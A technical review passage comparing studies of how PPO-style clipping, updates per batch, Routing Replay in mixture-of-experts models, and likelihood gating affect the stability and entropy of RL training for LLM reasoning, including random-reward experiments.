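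Zheng and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters on 4,096 mathematics problems. Correct answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong answers earned 0. Every update used 1,024 responses, 16 for each of 64 problems. To raise $N$ to 2, 4 or 8, they sampled 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 responses at a time instead of splitting a batch into smaller pieces.

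This design removes most of the side effects of changing $N$. Each gradient averages over the same number of responses, and each response contributes to only one update, so two runs with the same number of updates have trained on the same number of responses. The runs differ in the age of their samples, which is at most seven updates at $N = 8$.

Their algorithm, MiniRL, is REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards or by the length of the response. Each token contributes

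$$I(\rho_t, A)\; \min(k_t \rho_t,\, 5)\; A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $k_t$ is the mismatch between the sampling and training engines, $\rho_t$ is the importance ratio and $I$ is PPO's gate, here with limits of 0.8 and 1.27. The runs without clipping drop only the gate $I$ and keep the weight with its cap of 5. Zheng and colleagues sampled in FP8 and trained in BF16 to make the mismatch large, as a stress test.

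At $N = 1$, $\rho_t$ and $I$ both equal one, which leaves plain REINFORCE with a truncated mismatch weight. This version had the best scores and the most stable training of those compared at $N = 1$. Without the mismatch weight, entropy dropped sharply and training soon collapsed. Adding length normalisation kept training stable but lowered the scores. On-policy training therefore needed the correction for the mismatch between the two engines but not the clip.

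### Routing Replay

The results for larger $N$ depend on Routing Replay, a technique that only mixture-of-experts models need. In these models, an update can make a router send the same token to a different expert, which abruptly changes the token's probability. The importance ratio then reflects both what the model has learned and which experts processed the token.

Two engines with the same weights can still choose different experts. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the same responses through an inference engine and a training engine, using a model of the same size and family as Zheng's. About 10% of the routers picked different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the engines was 0.0015 per token, compared with 0.0006 for a dense model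 with 8 billion parameters.

Routing Replay records which experts processed each token and makes the training engine use the same ones. There are two versions:

- **R2** replays the experts that the *training* engine chose with the weights from the start of the batch.
- **R3** replays the experts that the *inference* engine chose while generating the response.

Suppose a layer uses two experts per token, and the training engine scores expert A at 2.0, B at 1.001 and C at 1.000, so it picks A and B. Rounding in the inference engine puts C slightly ahead of B, so that engine used A and C to generate the response. R3 makes the training engine use A and C from the first update on. R2 has no effect on the first update, because the training engine would pick A and B anyway. If that update raises C's score above B's, R2 makes the training engine keep using A and B for the rest of the batch.

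Both versions keep the same experts in the numerator and denominator of the importance ratio, so the ratio no longer jumps when the router selects different experts. R3 also removes the part of the mismatch that comes from routing. In Ma and colleagues' measurements, R3 halved the KL divergence between the engines, almost to the level of the dense model, and made large differences in token probabilities ten times rarer. It slowed training by 3.45%.

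The drawback of R2 is that it introduces a bias. In the example, the updated model would use expert C without replay, but R2 computes the gradient through B, so training adjusts an expert that the model would no longer use for this token. Replay also changes the router's weights on the experts, because they come from a softmax over only the selected experts, as the equations in *Router Drift Control* (2026) show. In their earlier paper on GSPO, Zheng and colleagues report that replay needs extra memory and communication and can limit the model's capacity, and that GSPO, which uses one ratio per response, trained stably without replay.

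Developers therefore don't use replay everywhere. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes training software in which R3 is optional for each training recipe. R3 does nothing for a dense model, and it may help little in asynchronous training, where the mismatch has many other causes.

### Clipping at two, four and eight updates per batch

Zheng and colleagues found that training collapsed early at $N = 2$ and $N = 4$ if they left out either clipping or Routing Replay. In the cleanest comparison, two runs at $N = 2$ both used R2, and the one with clipping stayed stable while the one without it collapsed. The same algorithm was stable at $N = 1$ with no active clip, so older samples seem to have made clipping necessary.

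The unclipped runs collapsed even though importance weights were capped at 5, so unlimited weights can't be the whole cause. But that cap is still much looser than the gate, which cuts off the gradient for a token with a positive advantage once its ratio passes 1.27. Zheng and colleagues did not try a lower cap or a lower learning rate in place of the gate.

Clipping alone did not prevent crashes either. Ma and colleagues saw training with ordinary clipped GRPO crash at step 120 when they used eight updates per batch on a fine-tuned version of the 30-billion-parameter model. GSPO did not crash in the same setting.

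Which version of replay worked better depended on $N$:

| Updates per batch | Result of replay |
|---|---|
| $N = 1$ | R2 changes nothing, and R3 gave no gain |
| $N = 2$ | R2 did better than R3 |
| $N = 4$ and $N = 8$ | R3 did better, and R2 could not keep training stable |

Zheng and colleagues suggest that R3's bias outweighs its benefit when samples are fresh, but not when they are older. At $N = 1$, R3 reduced the mismatch between the engines, but a run with R3 and no mismatch weight still failed quickly. Ma and colleagues had reported gains from R3 in on-policy training. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to Ma's shorter runs (at most 180 steps) and use of BF16 for sampling, which left a smaller mismatch to correct.

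Once training was stable, all values of $N$ reached similar peak scores on three sets of competition problems, so in this study more updates per batch made training faster but did not produce a better model. In the experiments by He and colleagues, by contrast, runs with $N$ above 1 ended below the on-policy run. Zheng's higher upper clip limit may partly explain this difference, since He and colleagues found that a higher limit slowed the loss of entropy.

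In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller mixture-of-experts model on answers from three different large models, then trained each version with $N = 2$, clipping and R2. All three versions also reached similar final scores. This supports their view that stability matters more than the starting data, although the experiment didn't vary clipping or $N$.

Checking the study takes a lot of compute. One update took 5 to 6 GPU-hours, so a run of 1,000 updates would take at least 5,000 GPU-hours. The paper reports no repeated runs with different random seeds, and all the clipping results come from one model.

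### A smaller model on an arithmetic task

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, used much smaller models. (The Zhang of *Train Less, Learn More* is a different person.) They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a dense model, on Countdown, a task where the model must use basic arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target. Each rollout batch had eight responses to each of 128 problems, and most runs split it into two mini-batches, so $N = 2$. The main runs had no KL penalty.

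One study removed the two parts of PPO's gradient, the importance weight and the clipping gate, separately. Removing only the weight barely changed GRPO's training, but removing only the gate made it unstable within 300 steps. Removing the weight was also harmless in DAPO and GSPO. These results agree with Yao and colleagues, who had found on much older samples that the gate mattered and the weight hardly did.

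Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, gave a different result:

| Dr. GRPO at $N = 2$ | Reward after 300 steps |
|---|---|
| Weight and gate | 0.74 |
| Gate only | 0.71 |
| Weight only | 0.73 |

Removing the clip from Dr. GRPO made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the updates: dividing by a small standard deviation makes the advantages larger, and Dr. GRPO skips that division. They leave open whether Dr. GRPO would stay stable without the clip for longer than 300 steps.

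They also removed both the weight and the gate, following GPG, which had reportedly trained successfully without either. Training collapsed after 120 to 180 steps in both runs. A strong enough KL penalty toward the starting model stabilised it, so at $N = 2$ a different limit on drift could again replace the clip.

At $N = 1$, GRPO improved at first, then collapsed during an 800-step run. By then, the model had moved far from its starting point. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics also deteriorated sharply late in training at $N = 1$. Zhang and colleagues conclude that on-policy GRPO fails because every ratio is one, so the clip can't limit the updates.

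Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 did not prevent the Countdown run from collapsing, and its reward fell to zero around step 900. But this penalty was very weak. Even a divergence of 1 per token, which would be an enormous change in the model, lowers the objective by only 0.001, while rewards range from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger penalty might delay or prevent the collapse.

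With more updates per batch, clipped GRPO remained stable:

| Method | $N$ | Peak reward | Final reward | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 0.74 | 0.72 | not given |
| LGPO | 8 | 0.77 | 0.76 | not given |
| GRPO | 16 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 2.21 |
| LGPO | 16 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| LGPO with PPO's clip | 16 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.64 |

LGPO, Zhang and colleagues' own method, replaces the clip. Adding PPO's clip to it at $N = 16$ lowered the final reward from 0.76 to 0.70, so in that setting the clip seems to have held learning back. The runs lasted 400 steps at $N = 8$ and 800 at $N = 16$. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether these runs used larger rollout batches or smaller mini-batches, which makes the rewards hard to compare with those at $N = 2$.

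Çağatan and colleagues' clipped GRPO runs collapsed with eight passes over the same responses, but not with eight mini-batches used once each. Stable training at $N = 8$ is consistent with these results.

### Limiting updates by likelihood

Likelihood-gated policy optimization (LGPO) filters responses only by how likely they are under the current model, regardless of how far their probabilities have moved. It divides the log-probability of the whole response by the number of tokens, $\bar\ell = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / T$, and removes the response's gradient if this average is above $-0.15$, which corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of 0.86. All other responses get the plain REINFORCE gradient. Since the rule doesn't use old probabilities, it can remove gradients at $N = 1$, where PPO's clip has no effect.

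Because the rule uses an average, it can also remove the gradient from uncertain tokens. Suppose a response has 90 tokens with probability 0.99 and ten with probability 0.3. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 0.88, so none of the tokens get a gradient, including the ten uncertain ones.

Zhang and colleagues motivate the rule with a theorem about KL divergence. If an update changes the probability of one token from $p$ to $p + \delta$, the divergence between the old and new distributions is at least approximately

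$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

For a change of 0.001, this is 0.000002 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.00005 at $p = 0.99$, about 25 times as much. Zhang and colleagues conclude that updates on very likely responses change the policy most, so training should leave them out.

The theorem is correct, but it compares equal changes in *probability*, and gradient descent doesn't make equal changes in probability. Take a choice between two tokens, where $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ depends on a score $z$. Moving the score by $\Delta$ changes the probability by about $p(1-p)\Delta$. Putting this into the formula gives a divergence of

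$$\frac{\big(p(1-p)\Delta\big)^2}{2p(1-p)} = \frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta^2}{2},$$

which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and about 25 times smaller at $p = 0.99$. For equal steps in the score, the near-certain token is therefore the *least* sensitive. Its gradient is also smaller, being proportional to $1-p$ when the advantage is fixed.

Zhang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that Adam rescales its steps, so small gradients can still cause substantial changes. But Adam rescales the combined gradient of the mini-batch for each weight, so a near-certain token still contributes little compared with an uncertain one. Even if Adam made the steps in the score equal, the second formula would apply. The theorem doesn't cover shared weights, which could change the result in a real network.

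The experimental case for the gate is stronger. When Zhang and colleagues discarded the same share of responses at random, training collapsed within 100 steps, so the gate's benefit did not come from using less data. Training also collapsed when they applied the gate only some of the time, and it collapsed sooner when they applied it less often. A looser threshold led to early collapse, and a tighter one limited the reward before training became unstable.

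Another test suggests that the collapse comes from updates that make responses *less* likely. When Zhang and colleagues removed only the likely responses with positive advantages and kept those with negative advantages, training still collapsed. On Countdown, the gate in the full method removed 24.7% of all training tokens. About half of these had an advantage of zero and would have contributed nothing anyway. The rest were mostly tokens with negative advantages (11.1% of all training tokens, compared with 1.5% for positive advantages).

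Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation that fits these numbers better than the theorem does. A wrong response usually contains many correct steps, but a negative advantage penalises every token in it. If the model assigns high probability to those steps, repeated penalties may damage skills it already has. The gate stops most of these penalties. Entropy also fell more slowly with LGPO than with GRPO, which could have helped training independently.

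The two methods had similar benchmark scores. After training on mathematics at $N = 4$, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 26.0% with LGPO and 25.5% with GRPO, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 34.0% with LGPO and 33.0% with GRPO. One epoch of training took 2.85 hours with LGPO and 3.37 hours with GRPO, because LGPO skips the forward pass for the old probabilities. At $N = 1$, LGPO loses this advantage if GRPO uses TRL's shortcut, which skips the same pass.

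### The two studies in one table

The table combines the results of both studies. A dash means that neither text states a result for that combination. At $N = 1$, clipping makes no difference, so one run represents the cases with and without clipping.

| Study and method | $N = 1$ | $N = 2$ | $N = 4$ | $N = 8$ | $N = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng, clip and replay | no gain from replay | stable | stable with R3 | stable with R3 | – |
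| Zheng, clip, no replay | stable | early collapse | early collapse | – | – |
| Zheng, no clip | same as with clip | early collapse | early collapse | – | – |
| Zhang, GRPO with clip | late collapse | stable | stable (maths) | stable | stable |
| Zhang, GRPO without clip | same as with clip | unstable | unstable (maths, weight also removed) | – | – |
| Zhang, Dr. GRPO without clip | – | stable for 300 steps | – | – | – |

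At $N = 2$, the evidence for clipping is fairly consistent, except for Dr. GRPO. The dense model needed only clipping, while the mixture-of-experts model also needed Routing Replay. The empty cells at $N = 8$ and $N = 16$ leave open how much sooner training fails without clipping as samples get older.

*MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, also called MOER, with an earlier one, LUFFY. Both train a model on its own responses and on solutions from a stronger model. MOER clips the importance ratio of the model's own tokens, and LUFFY doesn't.

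LUFFY became unstable late in training with rollout batches of 128 and mini-batches of 64 ($N = 2$). With rollout batches of 64 and mini-batches of 16 ($N = 4$), it collapsed in the middle of training and its entropy rose sharply. MOER stayed stable in both settings. Zhong and colleagues attribute LUFFY's instability to importance ratios that grow without limit as the updates on a batch add up.

But the comparison changes several things at once. The mini-batches at $N = 4$ were a quarter of the size, so the gradients were noisier. MOER also treats the stronger model's solutions differently and gives the model only part of each solution as a prompt. The ablation at $N = 2$ is a better test of clipping. Without the clip, MOER became unstable and scored lower. An upper clipping limit of 1.24 gave the best scores, while GRPO's usual 1.2 made entropy collapse.

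*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) tested SIS, a method designed to make most stale tokens count as on-policy, with $N$ between 4 and 16, and separately with clipping switched off. Without clipping, GRPO with SIS still beat ordinary clipped GRPO on mathematics and agent tasks. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, SIS and R3 each reduced the instability, and combining them worked best. Like LGPO and the KL penalty, SIS replaces the clip with another stabiliser, so its success doesn't show that GRPO would be stable without any stabiliser.

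### Why the studies disagree at one update per batch

Clipping can't explain the disagreement at $N = 1$, because it had no effect in either study. The two set-ups differ in several other ways.

| | Zheng and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 30 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 3 billion parameters, dense |
| Task | competition mathematics | Countdown |
| Correction for engine mismatch | weight capped at 5 | none stated |
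| Division by standard deviation | no | yes |
| Responses per update | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Result | stable | late collapse |

No experiment has changed these one at a time, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

Engine mismatch may explain the late collapse in Zhang and colleagues' run. They recomputed the old probabilities with the training engine, which hides the mismatch, and they list no correction among their settings. Zheng's run at $N = 1$ also collapsed without a mismatch correction. In the VeXact paper, the plain REINFORCE run with ordinary vLLM collapsed too, while the run with matching engines kept improving. A small dense model normally has a smaller mismatch than a mixture-of-experts model sampled in FP8, which would fit a late collapse.

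But the mismatch can't be enough on its own to cause the instability. LGPO was stable at $N = 1$ without correcting for it. Clipped GRPO was stable at $N = 16$, and the clip doesn't act on the mismatch when the trainer recomputes the old probabilities. The mismatch may still have contributed, for example by adding errors to updates that were already harmful.

**Division by the standard deviation.** Suppose seven of eight responses are correct. The wrong one has an advantage of $-0.875$ before the division and about $-2.65$ after it. As the model improves, groups with a single wrong response become more common, and each applies this larger penalty to tokens that the model may be confident about. These updates resemble the ones that LGPO had to remove to prevent collapse. Dr. GRPO's stability without the clip at $N = 2$ also supports this explanation.

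Zheng's algorithm has no such division, but Zhang and colleagues did not run Dr. GRPO at $N = 1$, which would have been the most direct test. The division also does not cause a collapse in every setting, since DeepSeekMath used it in a successful run that had a KL penalty and apparently $N = 1$.

**Batch size.** Zhang and colleagues doubled the mini-batch from 64 problems to 128 when they went from $N = 2$ to $N = 1$, so their comparison changes both the batch size and the number of updates. Each update at $N = 1$ used 1,024 responses (eight per problem), the same number as in Zheng's study. Batch size is therefore unlikely to explain why the studies disagree.

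More responses should also make the gradient less noisy, which appears to help in other runs. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) collects 74 training runs on mathematics, some with ordinary rewards and some with rewards from a critic. A run counts as failed if its entropy falls below 0.35 times or rises above 1.8 times its starting value.

| Updates and responses | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| $N > 1$, all batch sizes | 23 of 29 |
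| $N = 1$, 256 or 512 responses | 8 of 20 |
| $N = 1$, 1,024 responses | 0 of 25 |

The stable runs at $N = 1$ had a clip fraction of exactly zero, so clipping didn't make them stable. All eight runs with several updates and the usual clip range of 0.8 to 1.2 failed. But the runs also differed in reward, starting model and response length, and all eight failures at $N = 1$ used rewards that the final method dropped. The entropy criterion is also strict, since entropy in Jin and colleagues' experiments fell to a small fraction of its on-policy value while average accuracy stayed the same.

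The main runs in *Unlocking the Critic* had a setup much like Zhang's. They used a 4-billion-parameter model at $N = 1$, with 128 problems, eight responses to each, the same learning rate and no KL penalty. They lasted 300 to 378 steps, whereas Zhang and colleagues extended their on-policy runs to 800 because the collapse came late. The runs in *Unlocking the Critic* might also have collapsed if they had continued longer.

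Zhang's own comparison has a similar weakness. The main GRPO runs at $N = 2$ lasted 500 steps, so they don't show that clipping would have kept training stable for 800. The run at $N = 16$ lasted 800 steps without collapsing, which is evidence that run length wasn't the only cause of collapse. Long on-policy runs don't always collapse. He and colleagues trained a dense 7-billion-parameter model for 2,700 rollout batches at $N = 1$ without a KL penalty, and it kept improving.

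**Model and task.** A small model on a narrow task may become confident in its answers sooner, which would make penalties on wrong responses more harmful. The Countdown task can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang's 1.5-billion-parameter model also deteriorated at $N = 1$ on mathematics. Model size remains a possible explanation, because Zhang and colleagues tested nothing above 3 billion parameters. They acknowledge their results may not carry over to much larger models.

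The mismatch and the division by the standard deviation are the most likely causes, because removing each has stabilised training in a related setting. Both can be tested with little compute on a 3-billion-parameter model by repeating the Countdown run at $N = 1$ for at least 800 steps, once with truncated mismatch weights and once with Dr. GRPO's advantages, with everything else unchanged.

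## Training on random rewards: what clipping does besides limiting drift

Clipping removes some gradients and keeps others according to the sign of the advantage, so it can consistently push a model in one direction even when the rewards carry no information. Researchers have tested this by assigning rewards by coin flip instead of checking answers. Correct responses are then no more likely to be rewarded than wrong ones, so any change in the model must come from the algorithm or chance.

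### The average push from a random reward

Suppose every response gets a reward of 1 or 0 at random. After GRPO subtracts the group mean, the advantage $A$ averages zero and doesn't depend on what the response says. Without clipping, a token's average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[A\, \nabla_\theta \rho] = \mathbb{E}[A]\; \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \rho] = 0,$$

because positive and negative advantages cancel. Outside the clip range they can't cancel, since the clip removes one sign and keeps the other. Let $\mu = P(A>0)\, \mathbb{E}[A \mid A>0]$ be the contribution of the positive advantages to the average. The negative ones then contribute $-\mu$.

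| Token's ratio | Gradient if $A > 0$ | Gradient if $A < 0$ | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| below $1-\varepsilon$ | kept | removed | $+\mu\, \nabla_\theta \rho$ (probability rises) |
| between the limits | kept | kept | 0 |
| above $1+\varepsilon$ | removed | kept | $-\mu\, \nabla_\theta \rho$ (probability falls) |

When rewards are random, clipping on average pulls a token's probability ratio back toward the clipping range once it has left. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives this effect and calls it clipping bias. With one update per batch ($N = 1$), every ratio equals one, so the bias is exactly zero. Each update still moves the model, but in a random direction.

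The derivation assumes that a token's ratio doesn't depend on its own advantage. This holds if training uses each response once and keeps each group in one mini-batch, because all earlier updates then come from other groups. With several epochs, a token's advantage affects its ratio from the second pass on, so even the unclipped gradient may not average to zero.

Clipping's pull back toward the old probabilities favours common tokens. Suppose a model chooses between a common token with probability 0.90 and a rare one with 0.10, $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and advantages are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so $\mu = 0.5$. The common token can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, while the rare token's limits are 0.08 and 0.12. The average push on the rare token's score is $-0.5 \times 0.13 \times 0.87 = -0.057$ if earlier updates have raised its probability to 0.13, and $+0.5 \times 0.07 \times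 0.93 = +0.033$ if they have lowered it to 0.07. The downward push is 1.7 times as strong as the upward one. The upper limit is also closer, since the score has to rise by 0.20 to reach it but fall by 0.25 to reach the lower one. Over many batches, the rare token tends to lose probability to the common one.

### Random rewards with and without the clip

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty. Each rollout batch had 16 responses to each of 64 problems, split into mini-batches of 128 responses, so $N = 8$. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training with rewards for correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, and training with random rewards raised it by 21.4.

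They then disabled the clip in three ways and repeated the runs with different random seeds.

| Setting | $N$ | Accuracy across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Clip on | 8 | consistent gains |
| Clip removed from the loss | 8 | no real gain on average, but a very wide spread and some high scores |
| Mini-batch raised to 1,024 responses | 1 | no real gain, narrow spread |
| Rollout batch cut to 128 responses | 1 | no real gain, narrow spread |

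The paper plots the individual runs but doesn't tabulate their final scores, so it gives no exact figure for the spread. The runs with the clip removed from the loss are the best comparison, because they make as many updates as the clipped runs. Some of these unclipped runs improved a lot by chance, so a single one would be weak evidence either way.

The runs at $N = 1$ made an eighth as many updates per rollout batch as the clipped runs. In the longest comparison, they made 650 updates in 650 steps, while the clipped run made 5,200. But in the main experiment, accuracy had already improved after 50 steps, or 400 updates, though more slowly with random rewards than with the others. Fewer updates may therefore explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

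Greater certainty raised accuracy because this model already tended to write Python code, and its answers with code were more often right. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run the code, and got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, the extra code would have added about 10 percentage points to overall accuracy, roughly half of the gain. The average probability of the model's tokens also rose with clipping and stayed about level without it.

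Models without a useful habit of this kind gained little or got worse. The Llama and OLMo2 base models wrote no useful code. A fine-tuned OLMo2 model wrote code in 98% of its answers, but 21% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 40% of those without. Clipping bias can make a habit more common whether or not it helps.

The starting score also makes the gain look larger than it is. The same team's follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that a meaningless prompt raised this model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who reviewed several papers of this type, argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat the improvement that better prompting gives without training. Their objection affects how to interpret the 21.4-point gain but doesn't establish whether clipping produced it.

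### Replications that disagree

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) repeated the random-reward experiment with the same model, clip range, learning rate and group size, and got nearly the opposite result. Across several independent runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. The clip never acted on more than 0.2% of tokens.

They also argue from theory that the bias is too weak to teach the model anything, because in their settings the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the clip's correction. But this compares average sizes, and the unclipped part has a random sign, so it averages out over many updates. If it is 17 times as large, its total after $n$ updates grows like $17\sqrt{n}$, while the total of a steady correction grows like $n$ and exceeds it after about 300 updates. The calculation also treats the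 learning rate as a step on each token's score, which is not how updates work in a network with shared weights. The repeated runs are therefore stronger evidence against clipping bias than the bound is.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a model's strength determines whether random rewards help. They tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the answers of a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply after its gradients exploded around step 150. It also improved with clipping. Qwen's coding habit alone can't easily explain these gains, since they occurred in a Llama model.

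Chen and colleagues' theory doesn't fully explain these results. Suppose $n_c$ of the $G$ responses to a problem are correct. Accurate rewards would give the correct responses a total advantage of $n_c(G - n_c)/G$, before any division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Chen and colleagues prove that with random rewards this total is zero on average, with variance $n_c(G-n_c)/(4G)$. For $G = 16$, the standard deviation of the total is 1.0 when 8 responses are correct and 0.66 when 14 are. A strong model therefore trains more steadily, but its correct responses still have zero advantage on average, so the theory doesn't explain why its accuracy should rise.

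The benchmark may also explain part of the gains from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes a test in which models saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, which suggests that Qwen had seen many of them in training. On a benchmark the models had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, which was held after the models' training data ended. Chen and colleagues cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found that random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

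The review leaves the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. The first version of Shao and colleagues' paper, from June 2025, left the exact mechanism to future work, but the abstract of the February 2026 revision presents clipping bias as the explanation. The derivation holds under its assumptions, but the conflicting replications make it doubtful that the bias accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. Findings on how clipping affects entropy are much more consistent. In Chen and colleagues' Qwen runs, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it.

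### Upper and lower limits move entropy in opposite directions

The upper clipping limit stops unlikely tokens with positive advantages from gaining probability, which lowers entropy, while the lower limit stops unlikely tokens with negative advantages from losing probability, which raises it. Park, Kim and colleagues prove this in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) under simplifying assumptions, one of which is that the model usually has a single dominant next token. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. When they started from random weights, where all tokens are about equally likely, random rewards left entropy roughly constant.

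Their most direct test isolates the second update on a batch. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model on real rewards for one update and copied the weights and the optimiser's state. From that copy they made the second update four times, changing only the clipping, with neither limit, only the upper, only the lower, and both. Adding the upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015, and adding the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. These changes are tiny, but they come from a single update. The upper limit's effect was more than twice as large, which fits the longer runs on random rewards, where the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 reduced entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models.

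DAPO, from March 2025, counteracts this effect with a higher upper limit. *Klear-Reasoner* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives DAPO's usual clipping range as 0.8 to 1.28. If a useful token starts with a probability of 0.01 and every batch multiplies its probability by the upper limit, it reaches 0.5 after 22 batches with a limit of 1.2, and after 16 with a limit of 1.28.

Su and colleagues found that clipping often removes the gradients of tokens where the model could change its line of reasoning. Their method keeps these gradients but caps the weight at the nearest limit. With a random reward and an upper limit of 1.2, the average gradient for a token at a ratio of 1.3 is then $-0.1\mu\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, instead of $-1.3\mu\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ under PPO's clip. They report better and more stable training than with DAPO's limits.

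Jin and colleagues also varied the lower limit, which has received less attention. Loosening it from 0.8 to 0.72 caused the largest loss of entropy among their settings, and tightening it to 0.88 preserved more entropy than the default. Park and colleagues switched off one limit at a time while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on real mathematics rewards. The table gives averages over four benchmarks and three training runs, with standard deviations.

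| Limits | Solved at least once in 32 attempts | Share of attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 1.2 | 53.5% ± 2.7 | 38.0% ± 1.0 |
| Lower limit off | 50.2% ± 4.7 | 35.6% ± 1.8 |
| Upper limit off | 58.5% ± 2.6 | 38.2% ± 3.1 |

Removing the upper limit raised the share of problems solved at least once by 5 percentage points and left average accuracy about the same. With only three runs per setting, the drop without the lower limit could be chance. Entropy fell during training even without the upper limit because real rewards also make the model more certain, and clipping only adds to or reduces that fall.

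### What one update per batch removes

Setting $N = 1$ removes both the limit on drift and the clip's effect on entropy, so either could explain a change in stability. Suppose a run with the usual clipping limits loses entropy and stalls at $N = 4$, but trains well at $N = 1$. The fresher samples may have helped, or the upper limit may have been keeping the probabilities of rare tokens from rising. Similarly, a run that collapses at $N = 1$ might do so because nothing keeps it near the old policy, or because it has lost the clip's steady effect on entropy.

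In Jin and colleagues' experiments, going from $N = 1$ to $N = 4$ lowered final entropy about twice as much with the clip as without it, assuming the run without the clip also used $N = 4$. The clip would then account for about half of the fall in the clipped run, and stale samples, extra updates or smaller mini-batches for the rest. These are single runs on one model, but they suggest that He and colleagues, who blamed stale data for the early loss of entropy in their clipped runs, may also have measured some of the clip's effect.

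Even with random rewards, entropy can change at $N = 1$ without any bias in the average gradient. Chen and colleagues show that random updates tend to raise entropy in a very certain model and lower it in an uncertain one. For example, a model that gives one of two answers a probability of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.20. If a random update is equally likely to move that answer's score up or down by 1, the entropy becomes 0.09 or 0.38, which averages 0.24. With two answers, random updates raise entropy on average when the more likely answer has a probability above about 0.82, and lower it when the probability is below that.

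It is difficult to remove the bias and keep PPO's limit on drift, because the gradients that create the bias also correct the drift. A gate that ignores the sign of the advantage, such as the two-sided gate that Yao and colleagues tested on stale samples, has no bias under random rewards because it removes gradients for positive and negative advantages alike. But it also removes the gradients that bring a token back into range, and the runs that used it tended to collapse.

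A developer can still balance the two limits. Park and colleagues tried 15 combinations on their 3-billion-parameter model and could adjust its entropy gradually. To separate the two effects, a developer could choose limits at $N = 4$ that keep entropy close to its level in a run at $N = 1$, then compare the two runs with the same mini-batch size and number of updates. If the run at $N = 4$ still became unstable first, the clip's effect on entropy would probably not be the cause.
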